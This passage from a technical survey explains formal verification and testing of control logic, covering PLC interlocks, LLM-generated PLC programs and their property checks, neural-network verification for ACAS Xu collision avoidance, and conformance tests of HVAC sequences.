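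The engineer can repair the interlock by changing the second line to $R := r \wedge \neg F$. Then $R$ can be on after a scan only if the $F$ computed in that scan is off. This property is easy to prove because the argument doesn't depend on earlier scans.

Bounded model checking unrolls the loop for a fixed number of scans, say 20, and has a solver search for inputs that break the property. If the solver finds none, the property could still fail on scan 21. Induction covers all scans. The checker first shows that the property holds in the first $k$ scans from the starting state. It then shows that if the property holds for $k$ consecutive scans, starting from any state, it also holds in the next scan.

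### A verdict depends on the translation

Most model checkers read C or their own modelling language, so PLC programs must be translated first. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a translator for ladder diagrams, the drawings of contacts and coils in which engineers write many interlocks. The translator turns a diagram into a scan loop for ESBMC, an existing model checker. The paper was published in June 2026 and was substantially revised in October.

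They argue mainly that a verdict is only as reliable as the translation behind it. In the repaired interlock, forward and reverse look symmetrical on a relay drawing, but on a PLC the second line reads the value of $F$ that the first line has just written. If a translator used the previous scan's $F$ instead, the translated program would switch on both outputs when both requests arrive at rest, and the checker would report a fault that the real controller doesn't have. In the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues used, a textbook motor interlock was labeled "failing" because an earlier translation had made a similar mistake, reading previous-scan values. ESBMC-PLC proved the program safe, a second check through a different translator gave the same result, and the researchers corrected the label.

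They defend their own translation in several ways. The tool accepts only an explicit subset of the language and refuses nearly everything else, since verifying an approximate translation would mean verifying a program the engineer did not write. A proof on paper shows, under eight stated hypotheses, that one pass through the loop agrees with one scan of the diagram. A separate automatic query then compares the loop with the C code that MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler, generates from the same file. Of 229 programs, 210 were equivalent after one scan, 13 differed because of how the tool treats one input of user-written blocks, and the rest could not run. The comparison would miss a fault that MATIEC shares, and it doesn't test how timers and counters behave across several scans.

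Engineers can state five kinds of property in ESBMC-PLC:

- an invariant, which holds after every scan
- an absence, which never holds
- mutual exclusion, meaning that at most one of several outputs is on
- reachability, meaning that a given state can occur
- a response, which limits how long a trigger may go unanswered, in scans or milliseconds

All of them are Boolean expressions over Boolean variables, and the subset the tool accepts has no comparison blocks. The tool is therefore much better suited to checking the motor interlock than a minimum duct pressure of 25 Pa.

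On 241 benchmark programs, ESBMC-PLC proved 127 safe, found violations in 90 and refused 17. Dantas and colleagues do not count the other seven as correct, because their "safe" verdicts depend on an integer overflow. No verdict contradicted the corrected labels, and the median run took about 0.03 seconds. But 217 of the programs were written by the benchmark's own authors, so the score shows little about industrial code. Better evidence that the verdicts are right is that PLCverif, an older tool that shares neither the translator nor ESBMC, agreed on all 207 programs where the two could be compared. The restriction to a subset is a larger practical problem, since ESBMC-PLC accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects.

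Translation also affects what a checker can prove. When the researchers gave ESBMC the C code from MATIEC instead, it proved only 2 of the 127 safe programs. MATIEC's code contains a flag that lets a technician force a variable to a fixed value, and the induction had to allow for states in which the flag was set. After the researchers added facts such as "no variable is forced" by hand, ESBMC proved 117 of the remaining 125 programs.

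ESBMC's induction cannot prove some properties, however good the translation is. Suppose two counters count the same pulses and must reach their limit together. They always do, but the induction also covers unreachable states in which the counts differ, and one pulse from such a state can break the property. ESBMC-PLC left every correct version of this program unresolved. PLCverif proved them all with NuSMV, a checker that computes which states the program can reach. A rule such as "the setpoint must rise within ten minutes if requests persist" also depends on history, so proving it by induction would probably require extra facts about the stored variables.

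CERN, the particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif, which translates Siemens PLC code for several model checkers. Dantas and colleagues note that engineers have applied it to programs of industrial size. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, has model-checked safety logic for Finnish nuclear plants since 2008 and has found design faults.

Even with a perfect translation, the property can be wrong. Dantas and colleagues checked a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board. Their first property was that the light is on only if the sensor detects motion or somebody has switched it on by hand. The checker refuted this within two scans, but the error was in the property, because the light is supposed to stay on for 20 seconds after the last motion. The same run also exposed a real fault in the program. Pressing the button sets the manual switch and clears it within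 one scan, so the button never turns the light on.

### What the generation systems check

Several research groups have combined language models with compilers and checkers to produce PLC programs from English descriptions. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) and *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describe early systems. AutoPLC followed in 2025. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The main success rates reported for these systems measure different things.

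| System | What it checks | Who writes the properties | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Whether the program compiles, and a separate model of the design | The language model | 72.5% of 40 test programs compiled |
| Agents4PLC | Whether the program compiles, then the program itself | People checked those in the benchmark; in use, the user or the language model | 8 of 16 easy and 2 of 7 medium tasks passed |
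| AutoPLC | Whether the program compiles | Nobody | Over 90% compiled on 914 tasks |
| SemaPLC | Requirements, compilation and test runs; a separate judge then checks properties | The Agents4PLC benchmark, as corrected by PLC engineers | 72.6% of 117 tasks passed, on average over seven models |

In LLM4PLC, the language model writes both the PLC program and a model of the design, but the model checker examines only the design model. If the two differ, a proof about the design may not hold for the program. Liu and colleagues raised this objection and checked the code directly. All the programs they generated with GPT-4o compiled, but fewer than half passed the property checks.

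Tu and colleagues count a program as a pass if it satisfies at least 80 percent of its properties, a threshold they took from Agents4PLC. Their benchmark has 607 properties for 117 tasks, or about five per task. A program with five properties can therefore violate one and still pass. Because that one could be the property that forbids running a motor in both directions at once, the only sensible threshold for an interlock is 100 percent.

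In another respect, the measure is too strict, because it counts a property as failed when the checker reaches no verdict. In a separate set of SemaPLC's programs, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with on-delay timers. Dantas and colleagues got verdicts from PLCverif on all ten of their timer programs, so the missing verdicts probably result from how the SemaPLC evaluation translated programs and properties, not from a general limit on verifying timers.

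On the same 117 tasks, Agents4PLC averaged 63.9 percent, AutoPLC 62.4 and LLM4PLC 30.2. AutoPLC nearly matched Agents4PLC without any formal checking while it wrote its programs. This comparison comes from SemaPLC's developers, and an outside test was less favourable to their system. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran adapted versions of all four systems on 100 simulated tasks such as gripping, moving and handing over workpieces. Their simulator computes how the machine responds to each output and feeds the resulting sensor readings back to the program. SemaPLC, using GPT-5.5, completed 55 percent of the test cases, while GPT-5.5 alone completed 61 percent when it wrote each program once. The difference is within the statistical uncertainty, and the adaptation may have lowered SemaPLC's score, but the extra checking brought no visible gain.

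Compilation was an especially poor guide to whether a program worked correctly and safely. Of LLM4PLC's 100 final programs in this test, 99 compiled, but in 208 of those programs' 469 test cases, the program failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have appeared since, so all these rates probably understate what a current model can do.

### When the same model writes the program and its properties

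Users often struggle to write formal properties. When they provide none, Agents4PLC has a language model derive them from the description, industry standards and general safety requirements. But a model that has misunderstood the task can put the same misunderstanding into both the program and the properties, and the checker will then prove that the program satisfies the properties even though both are wrong.

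Kim and colleagues document such a case. A gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver. In the task description, input X22 confirms that the receiver has received the workpiece. The generated program treats X22 as a sign that the receiver is ready, and opens the gripper only when X22 is on. Two of the generated properties also make X22 a condition for opening, and the program passed the property check. In the simulated plant, X22 comes on only after the gripper has released the workpiece, so the gripper never opened in any of the three test cases, although the program broke no safety rule.

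The property check missed this partly because it leaves the inputs unconstrained. X22 can come on at any time in the checker's loop, so the gripper can open. Unconstrained inputs make a proof of a safety property stronger, because the proof covers more situations than the plant can produce. But they weaken a proof that the machine will finish its job, because the sensor readings that the job depends on may never occur in the plant. Checking whether they do requires a model of the plant, as Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out about outcomes in general.

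It is harder to establish how often a program that passes formal verification still fails. In the same experiment, 11 of Agents4PLC's 100 programs passed their generated properties, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 test cases. The gripper program accounts for all three failures. For another 14 tasks, the system ran out of attempts with a property still violated, yet those programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases. The success rate is 92 percent in both groups, and no program in either group broke a safety rule. The groups contain different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the verification result evidently did little here to separate working programs from failing ones. The check ran out of time on another 69 tasks, and their programs succeeded in only 42 percent of cases.

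Chen and colleagues measured this more directly, using tests instead of formal properties. Eight language models wrote tests for 24 tasks, and the researchers ran the tests on programs known to be correct. The correct program passed every test in only 75 of the 138 test suites that ran reliably. Each of the other 63 suites contained at least one wrong expected output, although 84 percent of all expected outputs were right. The researchers then planted small faults in the correct programs, such as a changed comparison. The suites that the original programs had passed caught 73 percent of the faults.

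A wrong test or property is more dangerous when it accepts a bad program than when it rejects a good one, because nobody gets a warning. A wrong rejection at least gives an engineer a reason to investigate.

In one of several attempted remedies, Chen and colleagues had the model write its tests before any code and kept those tests out of the context in which it wrote the code. They generated five programs for each task and used the tests to choose among them. This produced correct programs for 83.3 percent of tasks, compared with 81.7 percent when they took the first program that compiled. The separation prevents the model from fitting its tests to the code, but the tests and the code still come from the same model's reading of the same description. This limit also appeared in the gripper case, where the model had derived the properties without seeing the program.

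Tu and colleagues graded programs against properties that the generating model never saw. This removes the shared misreading from the final score, provided that the properties are right. The properties were often wrong, even though people had checked them when the benchmark's first version appeared. In a first audit, PLC engineers found defects in the properties of 43 of the 117 tasks. They and later reviewers corrected wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program, revising 53 tasks in total.

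A simpler safeguard detects properties that a program satisfies only because their condition can never occur. For example, "If the alarm sounds, the pump stops" is true of a program in which the alarm can never sound. ESBMC-PLC checks whether each property's condition can occur, and it found 2 of 207 properties whose condition could not. This check would not have caught the gripper fault, since X22 can come on in the checker's loop.

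Running the program against a simulated plant did catch it. The simulation takes more work to build and covers only the cases someone runs. Kim and colleagues also did not compare their simulated machines with physical ones.

Taking properties from a document that predates the generated program provides another kind of independence. If a plant's hazard analysis states that two valves must never be open together, that requirement did not come from the model. Someone still has to match the requirement to the right signals, and a model doing this can make the same mistake as with X22. But an engineer can check a list of signals against a wiring diagram much more easily than check a complete program. This is a good reason to take properties from existing interlocks and sequences rather than have a model invent them.

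### A fixed program and a model that runs live

Once a language model has written a PLC program, the plant can run it without the model. Engineers can read the program, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. After any edit, SemaPLC discards all earlier check results and repeats the checks, so the results apply to the version it delivers. A proof about such a program remains valid as long as the program, its hardware and the assumptions of the translation stay the same.

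None of the proofs described above applies to a language-model controller that chooses commands while the plant runs, because no ladder diagram or page of code represents its behaviour. A checker would have to cover billions of weights, the text of the instructions, the parser and any random choice among possible replies. A new version of the model would invalidate the result.

Engineers can instead prove the correctness of the PLC logic that the learned controller's commands must pass through. In the motor example, the requests $f$ and $r$ could come from a learned controller instead of the operator's panel. The proof of the repaired interlock would need no change, because it covers every possible sequence of requests, whether a neural network, a language model or a random number generator produces them. The interlock then acts as a shield, but one that an engineer writes and a checker proves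 correct.

This requires that the learned controller has no other way to set $F$ and $R$. If it can also write to the outputs over the plant network, the proof doesn't cover what happens to the motor. The engineer also has to decide which request takes priority. In the repaired interlock, forward takes priority when both requests arrive while the motor is at rest, but only because its line comes first.

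The interlock also permits behaviour that no operator would choose. A learned controller could command forward in one scan, reverse in the next and neither in the third, then repeat the cycle. With a 10-millisecond scan, the outputs would change direction more than 60 times a second. The property would still hold, because the two outputs would never be on together. But a contactor can take longer than one scan to open, so both contactors might briefly be closed at once. The usual remedy is a timer that keeps both outputs off for a second or two before each change of direction. The engineer then has to prove that the timer works too.

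## Formal proof: neural networks that stand in for aircraft collision-avoidance logic

A small neural network amounts to a few thousand lines of arithmetic, so a checker can analyze it directly, which it cannot do with a language model. The most studied example comes from aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers first specified the response to every encounter in a large table, and researchers later trained networks to reproduce it. Any network output can therefore be checked against the table.

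The table is part of ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed as the successor to the system that large airliners carry. The version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, tells the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns, and the networks reproduce its table for turns. Once a second, the system uses this table to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

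### How the table came about

Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand. Engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and put a price on events. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, costs a great deal. An alert costs a little, because it disturbs the flight. Dynamic programming then computes the value of each advisory $a$ in each state $s$ from the values of the states that may follow:

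$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the penalty for whatever happens in that second, written as a negative number. In flight, the computer finds the table entry nearest to the current state and issues the advisory with the highest value.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the turn table takes more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. The table stores five scores for each of 120 million grid points. Seven variables define a state: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Certifying new flight computers is slow and expensive, so the logic has to run on old designs, and Julian and colleagues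 aimed to fit it in less than about 120 MB.

### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first presented their solution in 2016. They trained a network to take the seven variables as inputs and return the five scores. The usual training method, minimising the squared error, worked badly. In many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error swaps them, and the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they favoured a wrong advisory raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. Over the whole grid, including the many points with no turn advisory, the network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02 percent of points, or about 2.4 million. The network took up 2.4 MB.

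The single network also took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one runs at a time, which removed the delay.

In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, a revised version of the table had 1.47 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. The first set of 45 networks had 1.85, about a quarter more. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45. If every encounter counts equally, the table had nearly 1,500 near mid-air collisions and the final networks had about 20 fewer, which is too few to call an improvement. The share of encounters in which the system reversed a turn rose from 2.7 to 3.1 percent.

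Julian and colleagues thus used two of the four relations between a learned controller and its reference: matching its output and performing no worse. Both figures are averages, so they can hide a dangerous advisory in a rare state. Agreement is ambiguous between grid points, where the table's output jumps from one entry to the next while the network's changes smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near collision that the table did not.

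### Searching a network for a violation

In 2017 a group at Stanford University moved from averages to proofs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, took 45 prototype networks of this kind, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal nodes in six layers. (The other two variables determine which network runs.) Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

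$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A node is therefore either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once a checker knows which nodes are active, it can treat the whole network as linear, which makes the problem easy to solve.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, two nodes, and the output $y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. To prove that $y$ never exceeds $x$, the checker looks for an input with $y > x$. If $x$ is positive or zero, the first node returns $x$ and the second returns zero, so $y = x$. If $x$ is negative, the first returns zero and the second returns $-x$, so again $y = x$. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every input.

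A network with 300 nodes has $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive nodes, far too many to try. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, delays choosing between active and inactive for each node. It builds on the simplex method, which solves linear inequalities by starting from trial values and repairing them one at a time. Reluplex stores each node's values before and after the ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU. It first repairs values that are out of range, then nodes whose two values don't match. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same node five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of every variable, and a node whose sum cannot be negative needs no split. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

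Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per query. None solved more than three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### The ten properties

The main experiment covered ten properties that the researchers expected the networks to have.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
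| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
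| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
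| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. On reflection, the researchers accepted this as proper behaviour, so the error was in the property. For property 8, Reluplex returned an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

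Property 3 shows how narrow such a proof can be. It covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the aircraft that carries the system. That aircraft flies at 980 feet a second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Katz and colleagues proved that the network never returns "clear of conflict" anywhere in this region. But the gap closes at more than 1,900 feet a second, so the two aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways, and it needs to move 500. If both are at the same altitude, an advisory at this point comes much too late to help. The outcome depends on what the networks advised during the previous half-minute, and none of the ten properties covers a sequence of advisories.

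A smaller weakness of the proofs is that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Its developers limited the rounding errors, but these could still produce a wrong verdict.

Later verifiers settle most of these questions in seconds or minutes. By 2025 the strongest could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, at least for narrow questions such as whether a slight change to one picture can change its label, but models with billions of weights are still too large to verify. The 45 collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 weights each, are still a standard small benchmark. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses them alongside digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs to test a method for verifying compressed networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

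### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether aircraft that follow these networks stay apart. Each advisory changes the next second's inputs, so Bak and Tran had to model flight as well as the networks. Their model favors the networks by assuming that sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Failures under these conditions therefore cannot be blamed on sensor errors, delayed turns, or changes in speed or intruder course.

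The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They first divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the altitude gap was closing. For each piece, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, for example, "weak left". They then ran the network on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and kept only the states for which it returns "weak left". They repeated this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the states traced back reach a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they form a complete path from a harmless start to a collision.

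The search found such paths in less than a minute. Because of the rounding, Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, and the aircraft collided there too. In many cases the equipped aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. In one case, the equipped aircraft had already left the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

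Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the networks with rounded inputs are safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The original networks might still fail on inputs between the rounded values, although an operator could in principle install the rounded version instead. At 964 feet a second, the original networks again led to a collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The equipped aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the altitude gap was closing, simulation found only one collision in roughly 20 million encounters.

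The collisions show that a network can satisfy properties 3 and 4 and still steer an aircraft into a collision. In *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties*, Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) conclude that authorities cannot certify such a network unless its safety has been exhaustively verified. The results don't show that compression caused the failures, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table in the same encounters, and the networks may have copied some of the fatal advisories from it. Nor do they show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. The networks are an early research prototype, and the published ACAS Xu standard, whose algorithms appear in EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II*, is built on tables.

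### Faults in the table itself

A table can contain dangerous advice too. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked a development version (run 13) of the table of climb and descent instructions for crewed aircraft. They worked with the ACAS X development team but built their own model of flight, so they didn't rely on the assumptions behind the table.

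For each advisory they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. Take an order to climb at a rate of at least $v^*$. Let $v$ be the aircraft's present vertical speed relative to the intruder, with $v^*$ measured the same way, and $a$ the lowest acceleration with which the pilot complies, a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once, then after $t$ seconds the aircraft has climbed by at least

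$$n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until it reaches } v^* \\ v^*t - \dfrac{(v^*-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

If the intruder is $r$ feet away horizontally, closes at $r_v$ feet a second and starts $h$ feet above the aircraft (negative if below), the order is safe when at every future moment

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h - n(t) < -100.$$

That is, the intruder is always either far enough to the side or far enough below. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no collision can occur as long as each advisory comes from inside its safe region. They also derived an equivalent formula that omits "at every moment" and that a computer can evaluate with simple arithmetic.

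They evaluated it at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory fell outside its safe region and some other advisory would have been safe. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 percent, were counterexamples. At the other points, either the table's advisory was safe or the method could not prove any advisory safe.

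In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 50 feet a second, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second, so they will pass in 22 seconds. If the aircraft keeps climbing, it will pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so the aircraft levels off after rising another 155 feet. The intruder descends to 89 feet above the aircraft's starting altitude, and they pass with 66 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began improving.

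Most counterexamples are less alarming, because the analysis assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever. The real system can correct itself a few seconds later, and often waits on purpose to avoid a needless alert. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin and colleagues (2016) therefore counted only cases in which a later correction might not help and a better first advisory existed. Between 32 and 899 million remained, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. They call this check a thorough test, not a verification, because in flight the system also interpolates between table points, and an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without being the best at any of its corners.

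These results cover only run 13 of the vertical table, which changed in later versions. A learned controller that copied run 13 perfectly would have passed any test of output agreement and still have ordered the aircraft above to stop climbing. Checking against the safe regions tests outcomes instead, and it works equally well for a table or a network.

Researchers have since extended this approach. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) covers intruders whose pilots make their own decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a way to derive the explicit formula automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the old proof when engineers rewrite the model. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer combine the two lines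 of research in a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a control rule already proved safe for unlimited time and uses a network verifier to check whether the network stays within that rule. The verifier needs to examine only single outputs, as Reluplex did, but the properties it checks come from a proof about whole encounters rather than an engineer's expectations.

### A network that falls back on the table

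Damour and colleagues (2021), a group including Airbus engineers, instead made the table the requirement. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, they objected that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and would not be enough for certification. They proposed using the network wherever it provably matches the table and the table everywhere else.

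They cut the space of possible encounters into boxes whose corners are points of the table. A network passes in a box $B$ if

$$D_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq D_{\text{table}}(B),$$

where $D(B)$ is the set of advisories that the controller can return in that box. If the table gives "strong left" throughout, the network must do so too. If the table gives "strong left" in one part and "weak left" in another, the network may return either, anywhere in the box. This is a band around the reference's output, and a tight one, since the table had only one advisory in 87 percent of the boxes.

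Damour and colleagues tested the idea for two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast but approximate verifier settled many of them in about 15 minutes. Slower exact tools, including Reluplex, needed another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. Two networks that the group had trained itself failed in roughly 170 boxes, which took about 4 kB to list. The older networks from the Reluplex study failed in about 40,000 boxes, which took 974 kB. Those networks had learned an earlier version of the table, which may explain part of the difference.

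In flight, a small conventional program looks up whether the current state lies in a failed box. If it does, the program takes the advisory from a stored extract of the table. Otherwise, it runs the network. This is run-time assurance with an unusually simple monitor, because all the difficult analysis is done before take-off. The design keeps almost all of the memory saving from replacing the table with networks. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the continuing project, gives the size of the table as 4 GB and that of the networks as 3 MB.

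The demonstration is still far from a complete system. Allowing the speeds to vary gives 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact tools would need at least eight months of computing, though many machines could share the work. Damour and colleagues argue that their chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof. Their 120-element argument for certification also includes simulated encounters that compare the hybrid with the table, in case matching the standard's data is not enough.

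Aviation authorities had no accepted machine learning standard for judging this argument. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, structures the argument to fit a standard that a joint European and American committee was still drafting. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, likewise describes work that the industry must finish before it can use machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems.

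Strict agreement suits this case better than it suits a building, because Damour and colleagues only wanted to store the same advisories in less memory. However, the hybrid also keeps the table's mistakes. If the turn table contains an error like the "do not climb" order in run 13, a network that avoids the error fails the check, and the hybrid uses the table instead.

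## Bench tests: control programs run against published HVAC sequences

Damour and colleagues could check a network against ACAS Xu box by box because their reference was already a table of numbers. Guideline 36 is written in English, so before engineers can test a controller against it, someone has to turn the text into something that gives a definite output for each set of readings. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has done this by rewriting sequences as executable diagrams in CDL. NIST and, later, a group of consulting engineers wrote test scripts, which list the inputs to give a controller and the outputs that the guideline calls for. Both efforts target conventional programs, where mistakes are common. *Modelica Meets ASHRAE*, by Wetter, Chen and colleagues, cites a 2002 finding by Barwig and colleagues that programming caused about a third of the errors in the control systems of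 large HVAC plants.

### Sequences as diagrams that a computer can run

CDL describes a sequence as a block diagram. Its smallest parts are elementary blocks, such as one that adds two numbers or one that delays an on/off signal. Given its parameters $p$, the time $t$, its inputs $u$ and any stored values $x$, a block returns outputs $y$ and new stored values $x'$:

$$(p,\, t,\, u(t),\, x(t)) \mapsto (y(t),\, x'(t)).$$

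CDL specifies what each elementary block must compute, and the manufacturer decides how to code it. Engineers connect elementary blocks into composite blocks, such as trim and respond, and connect those into the program for a whole air handler.

Two products could update the blocks in a CDL diagram in different orders and get different results. CDL therefore has a model of computation, which *OpenBuildingControl* (Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2022) sets out. A variable keeps its value until something changes it, every input has exactly one source, and calculating or passing on a value takes no time. Under these rules, two correct implementations must return identical outputs.

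Such rules can determine whether the motor interlock is safe. Its first version failed on a PLC because the line for the forward output $F$ used an old value of the reverse output $R$. The same formulas are safe as a CDL diagram because $F$ depends on the present value of $R$.

Steps that take no time can also cause faults. One sequence requires a plant with several stages to skip any that are unavailable. The laboratory's programmers first wrote this as "if a stage is unavailable, go to the next". When they told a simulated plant to step up from stage 1 while stage 2 was unavailable, it entered stage 2 for zero seconds before moving to stage 3. The plant appeared to skip stage 2, but entering it had triggered that stage's whole start-up procedure. They fixed this with a state machine, a construct that CDL had originally left out because manufacturers said their products could not support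 it. CDL now allows state machines inside "extension blocks", which can hold any code in Modelica, the modelling language that CDL is a subset of.

ASHRAE's committee on the Control Description Language (CDL) first met in September 2020 and released a draft for public comment in 2024. A second review ran from 20 June to 4 August 2025, according to ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2025). *Modelica Meets ASHRAE* gave early 2026 as the expected publication date. ASHRAE now lists the document as ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 231, without the P that marks a proposal, and is forming a committee to maintain it. The standard requires commercial programming tools to import and export control logic in CDL or in a companion format that is easier for software to read.

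### Comparing recorded outputs with simulated ones

Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues use the CDL version of a sequence as a reference implementation. An engineer records the inputs and outputs of an installed controller over a period varied enough to exercise the sequence. Software converts the units, feeds the recorded inputs to the CDL version and simulates what the outputs should have been. A program called funnel then draws a rectangle around every simulated point, sized by one tolerance for time and another for value, and joins the rectangles into an envelope. If $y$ is the recorded output and $y_{up}$ and $y_{low}$ are the edges of the envelope, the error at sample $t_k$ is

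$$e(t_k) = \max\big(0,\; y(t_k) - y_{up}(t_k)\big) - \min\big(0,\; y(t_k) - y_{low}(t_k)\big).$$

The controller conforms if the error is zero at every sample. The user can suspend the comparison when it would be meaningless, for example for the supply-air temperature setpoint while the fan is off.

The two tolerances correspond to τ and ε in the definition by Abbas and colleagues, but funnel checks in only one direction. The recorded signal must stay inside the envelope but need not follow every movement of the reference. If the simulated output contains a spike shorter than the time tolerance, a controller that misses it still passes.

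The published example used a commercial controller made by Automated Logic, set up on a bench. Its program calculated the fan speed for a single-zone system from six inputs, including the zone temperature and the heating and cooling signals. In a one-hour test, the fan-speed setpoint left the envelope after about 250 seconds. This sequence stores nothing from one moment to the next, so an unmatched starting state could not explain the deviation. Wetter and colleagues concluded that the program or its settings differed from the reference. Part of the difference may have arisen because the commercial controller calculated its own heating and cooling signals from the zone temperature, while the CDL version took them as inputs from another module. Wetter and colleagues suggested that Guideline 36 should state the inputs and outputs of each sequence explicitly.

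In a second example, which tested a zone's temperature setpoints, the researchers introduced an error at about 60 seconds to show what a failed test looks like. These examples show that the comparison works on commercial hardware, but they are too few to show how often installed programs deviate from the published sequences.

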